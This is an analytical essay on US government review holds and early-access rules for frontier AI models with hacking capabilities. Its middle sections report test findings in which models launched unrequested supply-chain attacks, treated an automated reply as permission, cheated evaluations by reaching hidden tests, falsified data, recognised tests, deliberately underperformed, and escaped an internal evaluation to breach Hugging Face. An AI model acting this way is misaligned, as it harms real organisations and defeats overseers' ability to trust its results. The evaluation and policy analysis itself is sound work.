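| 120 (four months) | 11% | 25% | 53% |
| 210 (seven months) | 6% | 14% | 30% |
| 365 (twelve months) | 4% | 8% | 17% |

A longer lag makes the percentages smaller, but it is good news for defenders, who have more time in total.

The calculation assumes that partners start work on the first day, that nobody steals the model and that the open equivalent is as good at hacking as the original. It also counts only the period of exclusive use, although part of the head start continues after a public launch because safeguards still hinder attackers.

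The effective head start is h + s(L − h), where L is the number of days until the open equivalent arrives, h is the length of the hold in days, and s is the share of the model's value to attackers that public safeguards block. If L is 120 days and the safeguards block nothing (s = 0), the head start is 13 days for the short preview and 30 for the longer hold. If they block half of the value, it rises to about 67 and 75 days. If they block 90%, it is about 109 and 111 days, so the extra 17 days of waiting add less than two days of protection.

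Nobody has measured s, and it would differ between a criminal novice and a foreign intelligence service. But the formula shows why people who trust safeguards see little point in a long hold. If s is close to 1, an early public launch also lets many more defenders start work, although the safeguards that block attackers will hinder defenders too.

The case for waiting is stronger if holding a model back also slows the people copying it. Chinese developers learn from American models partly through distillation, which they cannot easily begin before a model is public. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. If copying could begin only at the public launch, a 30-day hold would delay the open equivalent from day 120 to day 150. The longer hold would then be worth its full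 17 extra days, however good the safeguards were.

That is an upper limit, because Chinese developers can keep learning from older American models during the hold and also make progress of their own. If Anthropic is right that its new protections have already cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99%, a hold would also prevent less copying. Even so, ChinaTalk's argument is a reasonable answer to Sacks, who warned that "every month counts" because the United States was only six to nine months ahead. Delaying a release by a month does not shorten the lead by a month if the followers also have to wait.

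### The exclusion of open models

The federal framework covers only closed models, so officials can use it to lengthen the hold, h, but not to influence L, the date on which an open equivalent arrives. Delaying L by a day is worth more than lengthening h by a day, because holding back a closed model gives extra time to a few partners, whereas holding back the first open equivalent gives it to everyone who has software to fix.

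In August, Z.ai voluntarily postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and let selected security partners test the model in the meantime. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls these guardrails temporary, unlike the lasting access rules at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The exclusion does not stop the US government from examining open models. CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was the strongest open model at hacking that the testers had seen, though well behind the American leaders, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. AISI had planned to run its test only after Moonshot published the weights, when testing can warn defenders but cannot give them more time to prepare.

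Supporters of open models reply that defenders need them too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, replies that hospitals cannot adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. Open models are also cheaper to run, for attackers as well as defenders. A long run of AISI's network simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

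A federal hold on open models would matter most if an American developer took the lead, because that developer's release would then end the head start.

### What waiting costs

Apparently no one has published an estimate of what ordinary users lose during a hold. They lose only the difference between the new model and the best one they can already use, and only until the hold ends. A 13-day hold lasts about a quarter of the 49 days that a leading model typically keeps its lead.

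Developers that delay releases lose some of their lead. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back, according to Tech Trenches. Before its stock market listing, the company warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, but Tech Trenches gives no amount. Investors did not seem alarmed when Anthropic announced delays on 30 November. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, but index funds had to buy the stock, so the rise may have had little to do with the announcement.

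The harm to defenders outside the list is probably the most serious, because it reduces the safety that the delay is supposed to provide. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need access to the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations were in Glasswing, so at most one in a thousand had that access. The others could scan their code with public models, which already find many flaws but would probably miss the harder ones that Mythos was likely to find.

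The partners in Anthropic's survey found more than 1,000 flaws a day between April and July. By a rough calculation, a second group of the same size and skill that had to wait 30 days longer would find over 30,000 flaws a month late. Many of those flaws would sit in a queue anyway, so their fixes would be delayed by less than a month. But a company with engineers free to start on them immediately would lose the full month.

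On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for vetted security professionals and opened applications for Mythos more widely. Security teams and open-source maintainers could then apply for versions with fewer safeguards. This was six months after the first partners had started, and more than a month after Z.ai was due to release GLM-5.3's weights for anyone to download.

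## Whether a short review can find the dangers

Under the June order, a hold on a new model also gives the government up to 30 days to test it. CAISI has apparently published no findings on GPT-5.6, so most of the public evidence about what a short review can find comes from AISI, its British counterpart, and from private evaluators.

### What evaluators do in a few weeks

Evaluators usually want access to a model both with and without its safeguards. METR (2026) received both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

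The simplest tests are short hacking tasks. AISI has 95 of them at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

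Each of these tasks tests one skill, but a real attack combines many. AISI therefore also uses simulated company networks, including the 32-step exercise on which it later compared open and closed models. In April, Mythos Preview finished that exercise in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

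Human experts also attack the safeguards. AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but the effort its experts needed differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Officials therefore learn little from hearing that testers got around the safeguards unless they also learn how much effort it took.

Expert testing can take longer than a short review allows. In 2025 CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user, and continued testing it after release. The team found two security flaws and at first thought attackers could not use them. After further analysis, it combined them with another technique into an attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

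Evaluators can also question the developer's staff, as CAISI did when OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington. This probably saves time, because the people who built a model can explain a strange result faster than outsiders can investigate it. But the evaluators then depend partly on the company they are reviewing.

### Attacks that nobody requested

Most hacking tests measure what a model can do when someone tells it to attack. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI also tested whether the model would attack targets it had no permission to touch. It gave Astra difficult security challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet's responses, so no real system was at risk.

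A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of test runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off during the test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a lower figure of 12% (60 of 499 runs) for AISI's test. The reason for the difference is unclear. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card on 3 September, so the two figures may come from different sets of runs.

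The wording of the instructions mattered more. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra misbehaved in only 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%. A reviewer who used only the stricter wording could easily have missed the problem. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n, where p is the fraction of runs in which the model misbehaves. At 0.4%, a reviewer would see no misbehaviour in 100 runs about two times in three, and would need about 750 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

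Astra also often asked for permission before acting, which the two older models never did. The reply was an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the message was probably automated.

### METR's problem with cheating

METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR normally estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. It uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

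METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model exploited the test environment to learn about the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
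|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The usual method may underestimate the model, because Sol might have been able to solve some of the tasks honestly. Counting the attempts as successes probably overestimates it, since finding the answer to a long task doesn't show that the model could do the work. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model.

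In a security review, cheating is also a relevant result, because a model that breaks into the grading system instead of doing the exercise would be useful to an attacker. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so METR's difficulty was not unusual.

METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it did not change its conclusions at their request. But it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

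### Why a good result can mislead

Models can often tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra. Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. It mostly behaved well. In one simulated research task, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model recognised the tests so often and Apollo had so little time.

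Test awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated. If it attacked only because it knew the environment was simulated, the 29.2% figure overstates the danger. However, AISI points to earlier security incidents in which other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before attacking. A model that attacks only when it believes it is in a simulation could therefore still attack real systems.

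METR would worry more about a future model that showed far less bad behaviour than Sol, because the model might have learned to hide it. METR says tests before release cannot rule this out, and that checking would require deep access to the company's internal systems. A 30-day review of a finished model is unlikely to provide that access.

Better tools can also make a model more capable after the review. In its narrow tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task and uses simple supporting software so that it can compare models over time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from AISI, acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. In the 32-step exercise, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and still expected models to do better with more. Someone with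 a larger budget or better software could get more out of a released model than the reviewer did.

The developer may also release a different version from the one the reviewer tested. In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the 32-step exercise in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, luck could explain that difference. But the newer version also finished AISI's other simulated network, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates.

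This is probably the easiest of these problems to reduce. METR received the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and a reviewer could repeat the most important tests whenever the developer makes a substantial change. That would be harder if the developer kept making changes until the day before launch.

### Tests that take months to build

Models can quickly become too capable for a test to measure. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so the company built another version of the test from 20 more recent flaws.

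Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a much harder simulated network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no planted route for an attacker. On 1 December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved it in all 11 completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

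GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so a government evaluator could fit many attempts into a 30-day review, but not the five months it took to build the test. A short review can therefore use only tests that exist when the model arrives. AISI published its Astra result almost three months after OpenAI began releasing the model.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports important limits to this result. A set-up error let the models reach protected services that they should have had to break into first. Some Windows protections were off, and no security staff responded to the attack. The network was small and had none of the cloud services most organisations use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but it thought the newest models could perhaps compromise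 some British companies by themselves.

Private testers had found clearer limits when Astra launched. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model substantially outperformed its predecessor on easy, medium and hard challenges but solved none at the "Elite" level. Irregular tested it against current commercial software and hardware, whereas AISI's network ran software without the latest patches, so both results may be right. Together they suggest that a review based on one kind of target can give the wrong impression of how a model would perform against another.

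OpenAI had already placed Astra at the Critical level, so nobody needed Zero Energy to see that it was dangerous. A few weeks of testing can probably detect a jump that large, but a short review is less reliable for finding the upper limit of a model's abilities or a rare kind of misbehaviour.

### The Hugging Face breach and the timing of a review

Even a perfect review just before release would have come too late to prevent July's Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal evaluation.

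A government review can create the same danger. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July with some safety filters off and access to the open internet. AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), and some were directed at real people and organisations. OpenAI attributed two of them to GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had told the agents which networks they were allowed to attack, but not how they were allowed to use the internet.

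AISI ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access. This made them safer but less realistic, because a human attacker could look things up and download tools.

The breach is a good reason to check models before internal use, as some of the proposed laws would require. Afterward, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that Astra models had to pass before employees could use them, and restricted their use for a period after they passed. It also began monitoring all of Astra's internal tool use with a system that alerts staff who can stop a task.

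An earlier check would have helped only if it included the right test. AISI based its test of out-of-scope attacks on cases in which models had already attacked real open-source projects. METR saw a milder warning sign in June, when GPT-5.6 Sol exploited its test environment to get the answers. METR considered this undesirable behaviour, but also a reassuring sign that OpenAI could detect such problems. AISI says its methods can find repeats of known failures, but that finding new kinds remains an open problem.

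A review at release is still useful because release gives many more people, including criminals, access to the model. Before then, outsiders who want to misuse a model generally have to steal it or get access through someone who already has it. Once it is released, they can sign up and try to get around its safeguards, which the review can test beforehand.

A company could also miss a rare problem during testing, then see it every day after launch because the model is used so much more. In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misaligned behaviour, or about one per 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 flags. This is only an illustration, because public users have different tasks and some flags may be mistaken.

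### CAISI's capacity and the order to stop publishing

CAISI is the obvious American body to carry out these reviews. The US Department of Commerce assigned it to lead unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. But its leadership has been unstable in 2026. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In a letter to the Commerce Department on 13 August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) cited reports that the White House had also ousted another leader, Chris Falls, and complained that CAISI still had no permanent director.

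The White House directive that curbed CAISI in June reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. The Wall Street Journal named Cairncross among the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, then wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI resume publishing (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Khanna later asked the Commerce Department to justify the block.

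The two letters make the report more credible but do not independently confirm it, since both politicians may have relied on the press. The block was either incomplete or did not apply to work with allies, because AISI published the two bodies' joint assessment of Kimi K3 in late July.

A detailed public report could show attackers which model to use, and developers may cooperate less with a voluntary reviewer that publishes their failures. But Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and strengthen the field. He also warned that the June order lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). If he is right, a company could complete a review without learning everything officials found.

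AISI is more open. It has published detailed results on American models, including unflattering ones, and disclosed its own accident in July. But it has no regulatory power, receives no information about how companies train their best models, and shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

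## Who gets early access and who chooses them

Altman accepted government testing of GPT-5.6 but objected to officials choosing its first customers. A government can test a model without choosing who gets early access. It could test for 30 days while the developer gives thousands of vetted defenders access, or it could finish testing in a week but limit early access to 20 companies that officials like. The public would get the model sooner under the second arrangement, but a few companies would gain a much larger advantage over their rivals.

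There are three main ways to choose early users. The developer can vet applicants itself, as OpenAI does for its security programme, Daybreak. Government officials can approve the names, as they did for the GPT-5.6 preview. The third way is to publish criteria and admit any applicant who meets them, but apparently no American developer or agency fully does this yet.

| | Developer vets applicants (Daybreak) | Government approves names (GPT-5.6 preview) | Published criteria |
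|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Adults and organisations doing authorised security work | No public application process | Anyone who meets the stated conditions |
| Numbers | April goal of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams | About 20 companies at first | No limit unless the rules set one |
| Country limits | None listed | None published | The rules would have to list them |
| Appeal after a refusal | None listed | None known | The rules could guarantee one |

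### How OpenAI vets defenders

OpenAI says its Daybreak Access programme, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue makes some models refuse less often when a defender asks them to analyse malware or check a reported flaw. Daybreak Red also covers penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems) and developing exploits. Individuals can apply for Blue, but only organisations can apply for Red.

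Red members can use the specialised model GPT-5.6 Cyber but need separate approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which CyberScoop described as the programme's highest tier when it was in preview, is now open only to customers who already have it. Blue members get none of these models and have standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so individual defenders using OpenAI's strongest general models face the same refusals as everyone else.

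An individual applicant must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, prove their identity and own a physical security key. Organisations may have to describe their security skills and the work they plan to do. Neither meeting these conditions nor signing a contract with OpenAI guarantees approval. The company also considers risk, the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

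That last test is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI promised in the spring. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) favoured "clear, objective criteria" and said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Applicants can't check for themselves whether OpenAI will think they strengthen an ecosystem, as they can with a requirement to own the right security key. However, OpenAI said it would automate these decisions over time, which may reduce its discretion.

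A developer also has commercial reasons to prefer some applicants. Amazon and Google, which have both invested in Anthropic, were among the first partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's equivalent programme. They were still sensible choices because so much of the world depends on their software, but a small competitor of either might reasonably want someone else to choose the partners.

### How officials approved names

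OpenAI proposed companies for the GPT-5.6 preview, and the government gave feedback. OpenAI did not even disclose what kinds of organisations took part, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included a hospital or a water company. OpenAI had been more open about its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in April, when *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first organisations in it.

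There is no public account of how an organisation could get onto the GPT-5.6 list or the list of roughly 100 for Anthropic's Mythos 5, or how it could challenge its exclusion.

In July officials reportedly planned to extend this method to the companies' standing programmes. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* summarises a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that the access lists for Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval. These approvals would go through Gold Eagle, a new federal clearinghouse for software flaws. Webull's *Trump Administration Seeks Control*, covering the same report, says more cautiously that the change could come with future rollouts. A White House official again denied that the government approves releases.

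It is unclear whether the change ever took effect. OpenAI's current rules for Daybreak mention its own review of applications but no government approval. However, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* treats the "trusted partner" programme as one the administration runs, and suggests membership may be one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America".

### Should officials choose?

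One good argument for letting officials choose is that they can put critical infrastructure first, even if a developer would earn more from another customer. A regional power company may spend little on AI, but a successful attack on it could harm far more people than an attack on a large advertising firm. Under the June order, agencies already had to help rural hospitals and local utilities get AI security tools, and early access to a new model would be one way to do that.

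Officials can also check applicants against intelligence that companies don't have. OpenAI's identity checks can confirm that applicants are who they claim to be, but may not reveal that a foreign intelligence service pays them. This is a better reason to let officials veto suspicious applicants than to let them write the list. If the FBI or the NSA knows that a company is a front, it can object to that company and leave the other choices to the developer.

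The argument about infrastructure is also weaker if developers already want to help these organisations. OpenAI proposed in its April action plan to extend Trusted Access for Cyber to state and local governments and smaller infrastructure providers, according to TechInformed. OpenAI does not publish a breakdown of the programme's members, so it is unclear whether it has done this on a large scale.

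The most obvious danger of official selection is favouritism. The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* suggested that companies might need to be on the administration's side to get into programmes like Glasswing, though the policy analysts it contacted thought some rule was better than none. No public evidence shows that a company lost its place for political reasons, but nobody has published a list of refusals that might contain such evidence. Judge Lin's finding that the government retaliated against Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute gives some grounds for the worry.

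Early access can also be worth money. The law firm Fenwick warned that if trusted partners get capabilities their competitors must wait for, the selection process "may matter as much as the models themselves". A security company with a two-week lead could find flaws in a customer's software before its rivals could look. Fenwick thought growing companies should worry about whether they could get into an early-access programme. A developer that picks its own partners creates the same advantage, but a company it refuses can go to another developer. If the government refuses a company early access to all the leading American models, the company's only alternative is open-weight models.

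### Allied governments and foreign companies

OpenAI expanded the GPT-5.6 preview globally only two days before the public launch, which suggests that the first partners were mostly or entirely American. Anthropic's foreign partners waited longer to regain access to Mythos 5.

It is also unclear how the August framework treats allies. When Axios asked whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners, the European Union declined to comment and the UK did not respond. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a "quiet relocation" of decisions about access away from open politics.

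Allies can still get access through the companies. Britain's AISI has tested several of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI has a separate Daybreak application for governments. But testing access does not help a British hospital repair its software, and a US administration that controls the partner lists could block access through Daybreak.

Starting with American organisations may be safer, because US agencies can investigate them more easily and a foreign partner might pass any flaws it finds to its own intelligence service. But countries mostly use the same software. If a German company finds a flaw in Linux and reports it, American users get the patch too. Keeping close allies out therefore deprives the United States of some of the protection that early access is supposed to provide.

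### Did secrecy help the largest companies?

Smaller developers complained as soon as the White House briefed the industry in August. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that they feared customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Companies that work with open-weight models did not know whether they could submit one for review, or what would happen if they did. Semafor also expected that companies outside the briefing might face a difficult choice about whether to join a process they had not seen.

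On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), argued that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench their models and lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. The signatories included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress and Public Citizen. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued earlier that month to enforce a freedom-of-information request for the framework and the legal authority behind it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

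The coalition's impressive breadth is weak evidence that small developers lost business. None of the signatories appears to be an AI developer, and Nolan describes smaller companies' worries without naming any that lost a customer. The August and September complaints also overlap, since both came from Americans for Responsible Innovation and the R Street Institute, whose fellow Adam Thierer had already told Nolan that officials were creating a "de facto licensing regime".

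Reports differ on who attended the briefing. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies attended, and Gold wrote that the administration generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its conversations. But Forlini, Nolan's colleague at Fortune, cited sources who said "a variety of smaller companies" came. These accounts could all be right if officials held more than one meeting, or if "smaller" meant only smaller than a company like Microsoft.

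Secrecy probably gave the large developers only a modest advantage over others. The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities, so most small developers have nothing to submit. Nolan reports that some people expect the exclusion of open models to help companies trying to catch up, because those companies would face fewer obstacles. The large developers also left the August meeting without a copy of the framework.

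The advantage is likely to be greater among the companies that use the models. A large bank or security vendor that already deals with OpenAI and the White House can ask them how to become a trusted partner. A small company without those contacts may be better qualified, but it has no published rules to consult.

### The argument over publishing criteria

Officials might reasonably worry that a developer would use a published threshold to avoid review. If the government reviewed every model that solved at least 60% of a known set of hacking tasks, a developer could train its model to solve 59%. Astra can do badly in tests on purpose, which makes this technically plausible. Attackers could also use detailed test results to decide which model was worth stealing.

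This argument is strong for test questions and exact scores, but a general description of the threshold is safer to publish. OpenAI already tells the public what a model must be able to do to count as Critical in cybersecurity, without releasing every test it uses. A developer also has little reason to cheat in a voluntary review that it can skip, so the argument would matter more if Congress made the review compulsory.

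The rules for choosing partners are a separate matter, and publishing them would reveal almost nothing about how officials test a model. Even the coalition accepted that the government might need to keep some parts of the framework secret. Officials could publish:

- which sectors get access first and how many places each has
- what applicants must prove about their ownership, staff and security
- which countries are eligible, and how the rules treat foreign employees
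- what partners may use the model for and what records they must keep
- which office decides, how long it has and how a refused applicant can appeal.

A hostile intelligence service could use a published list of requirements to prepare a convincing front company. OpenAI accepts a similar risk by publishing its own requirements, and officials could keep their background checks secret. US bank supervisors similarly publish the criteria they use to rate banks but keep each bank's rating confidential. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that people outside a bank should know how regulators define violations.

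American security clearances offer a model for appeals. The government publishes its guidelines on who may see classified information. Under a 1995 executive order, it must normally give a refused applicant a written explanation, as detailed as national security permits, and a chance to appeal to a panel. An agency head can withhold these rights in exceptional cases. A trusted-partner programme could do the same without revealing to suspected spies how officials had identified them.

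A harder problem is that open criteria might admit too many partners. Suppose each partner has a 0.1% chance of letting an attacker use its access. If these risks are independent, the chance that at least one of n partners does so is 1 − 0.999^n, which is about 2% for 20 partners, 18% for 200 and 63% for 1,000. The 0.1% is illustrative, and a developer can cut off a partner's access when it notices a problem. Still, officials might want to limit the number of partners, and the rules would then need a way to choose among qualified applicants, which could be giving priority to certain sectors or drawing lots.

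### A hospital-security firm outside the first 20

A hypothetical 15-person company that protects the networks of 40 rural hospitals learns on 26 June that it is not among the roughly 20 organisations with access to GPT-5.6.

Under government approval, a company left off the initial list could not apply for access itself. It could ask OpenAI to propose its name when the list grew the following week, but if it heard nothing, it could not tell whether officials had rejected it or OpenAI had never proposed it. It waited at most 13 days for the public launch and could use older models in the meantime, whereas it might have waited months for Mythos.

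Under OpenAI's current Daybreak rules, the company could apply for Blue straight away and use it to analyse malware or check its own code. It could test a hospital's network only with the hospital's explicit authorisation. It could not build its Daybreak access into a product for the hospitals, because OpenAI limits that access to internal work.

It would need a separate partner programme for that. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* describes an arrangement in which a security company's trained staff operate the model and its customers receive the results, which would suit a business like this one. The firm would apply through a form, and OpenAI would decide whether its work was a good fit. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* names Cloudflare and Cisco as examples of the companies the original partner programme was meant for, so a firm of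 15 might struggle to get OpenAI's attention.

If the criteria were published, the company could read them months before a launch and collect its hospital contracts and ownership records. It would also need a way to qualify before the model arrived. If it could apply only once a 13-day preview had started, even a two-week appeal would end after the model's general release. A standing register of approved defenders, valid for every new release, would let it qualify in advance. The company might still miss out if 500 firms qualified for 20 places, but it would know it had met the standard and could ask for more places for companies that protect hospitals.
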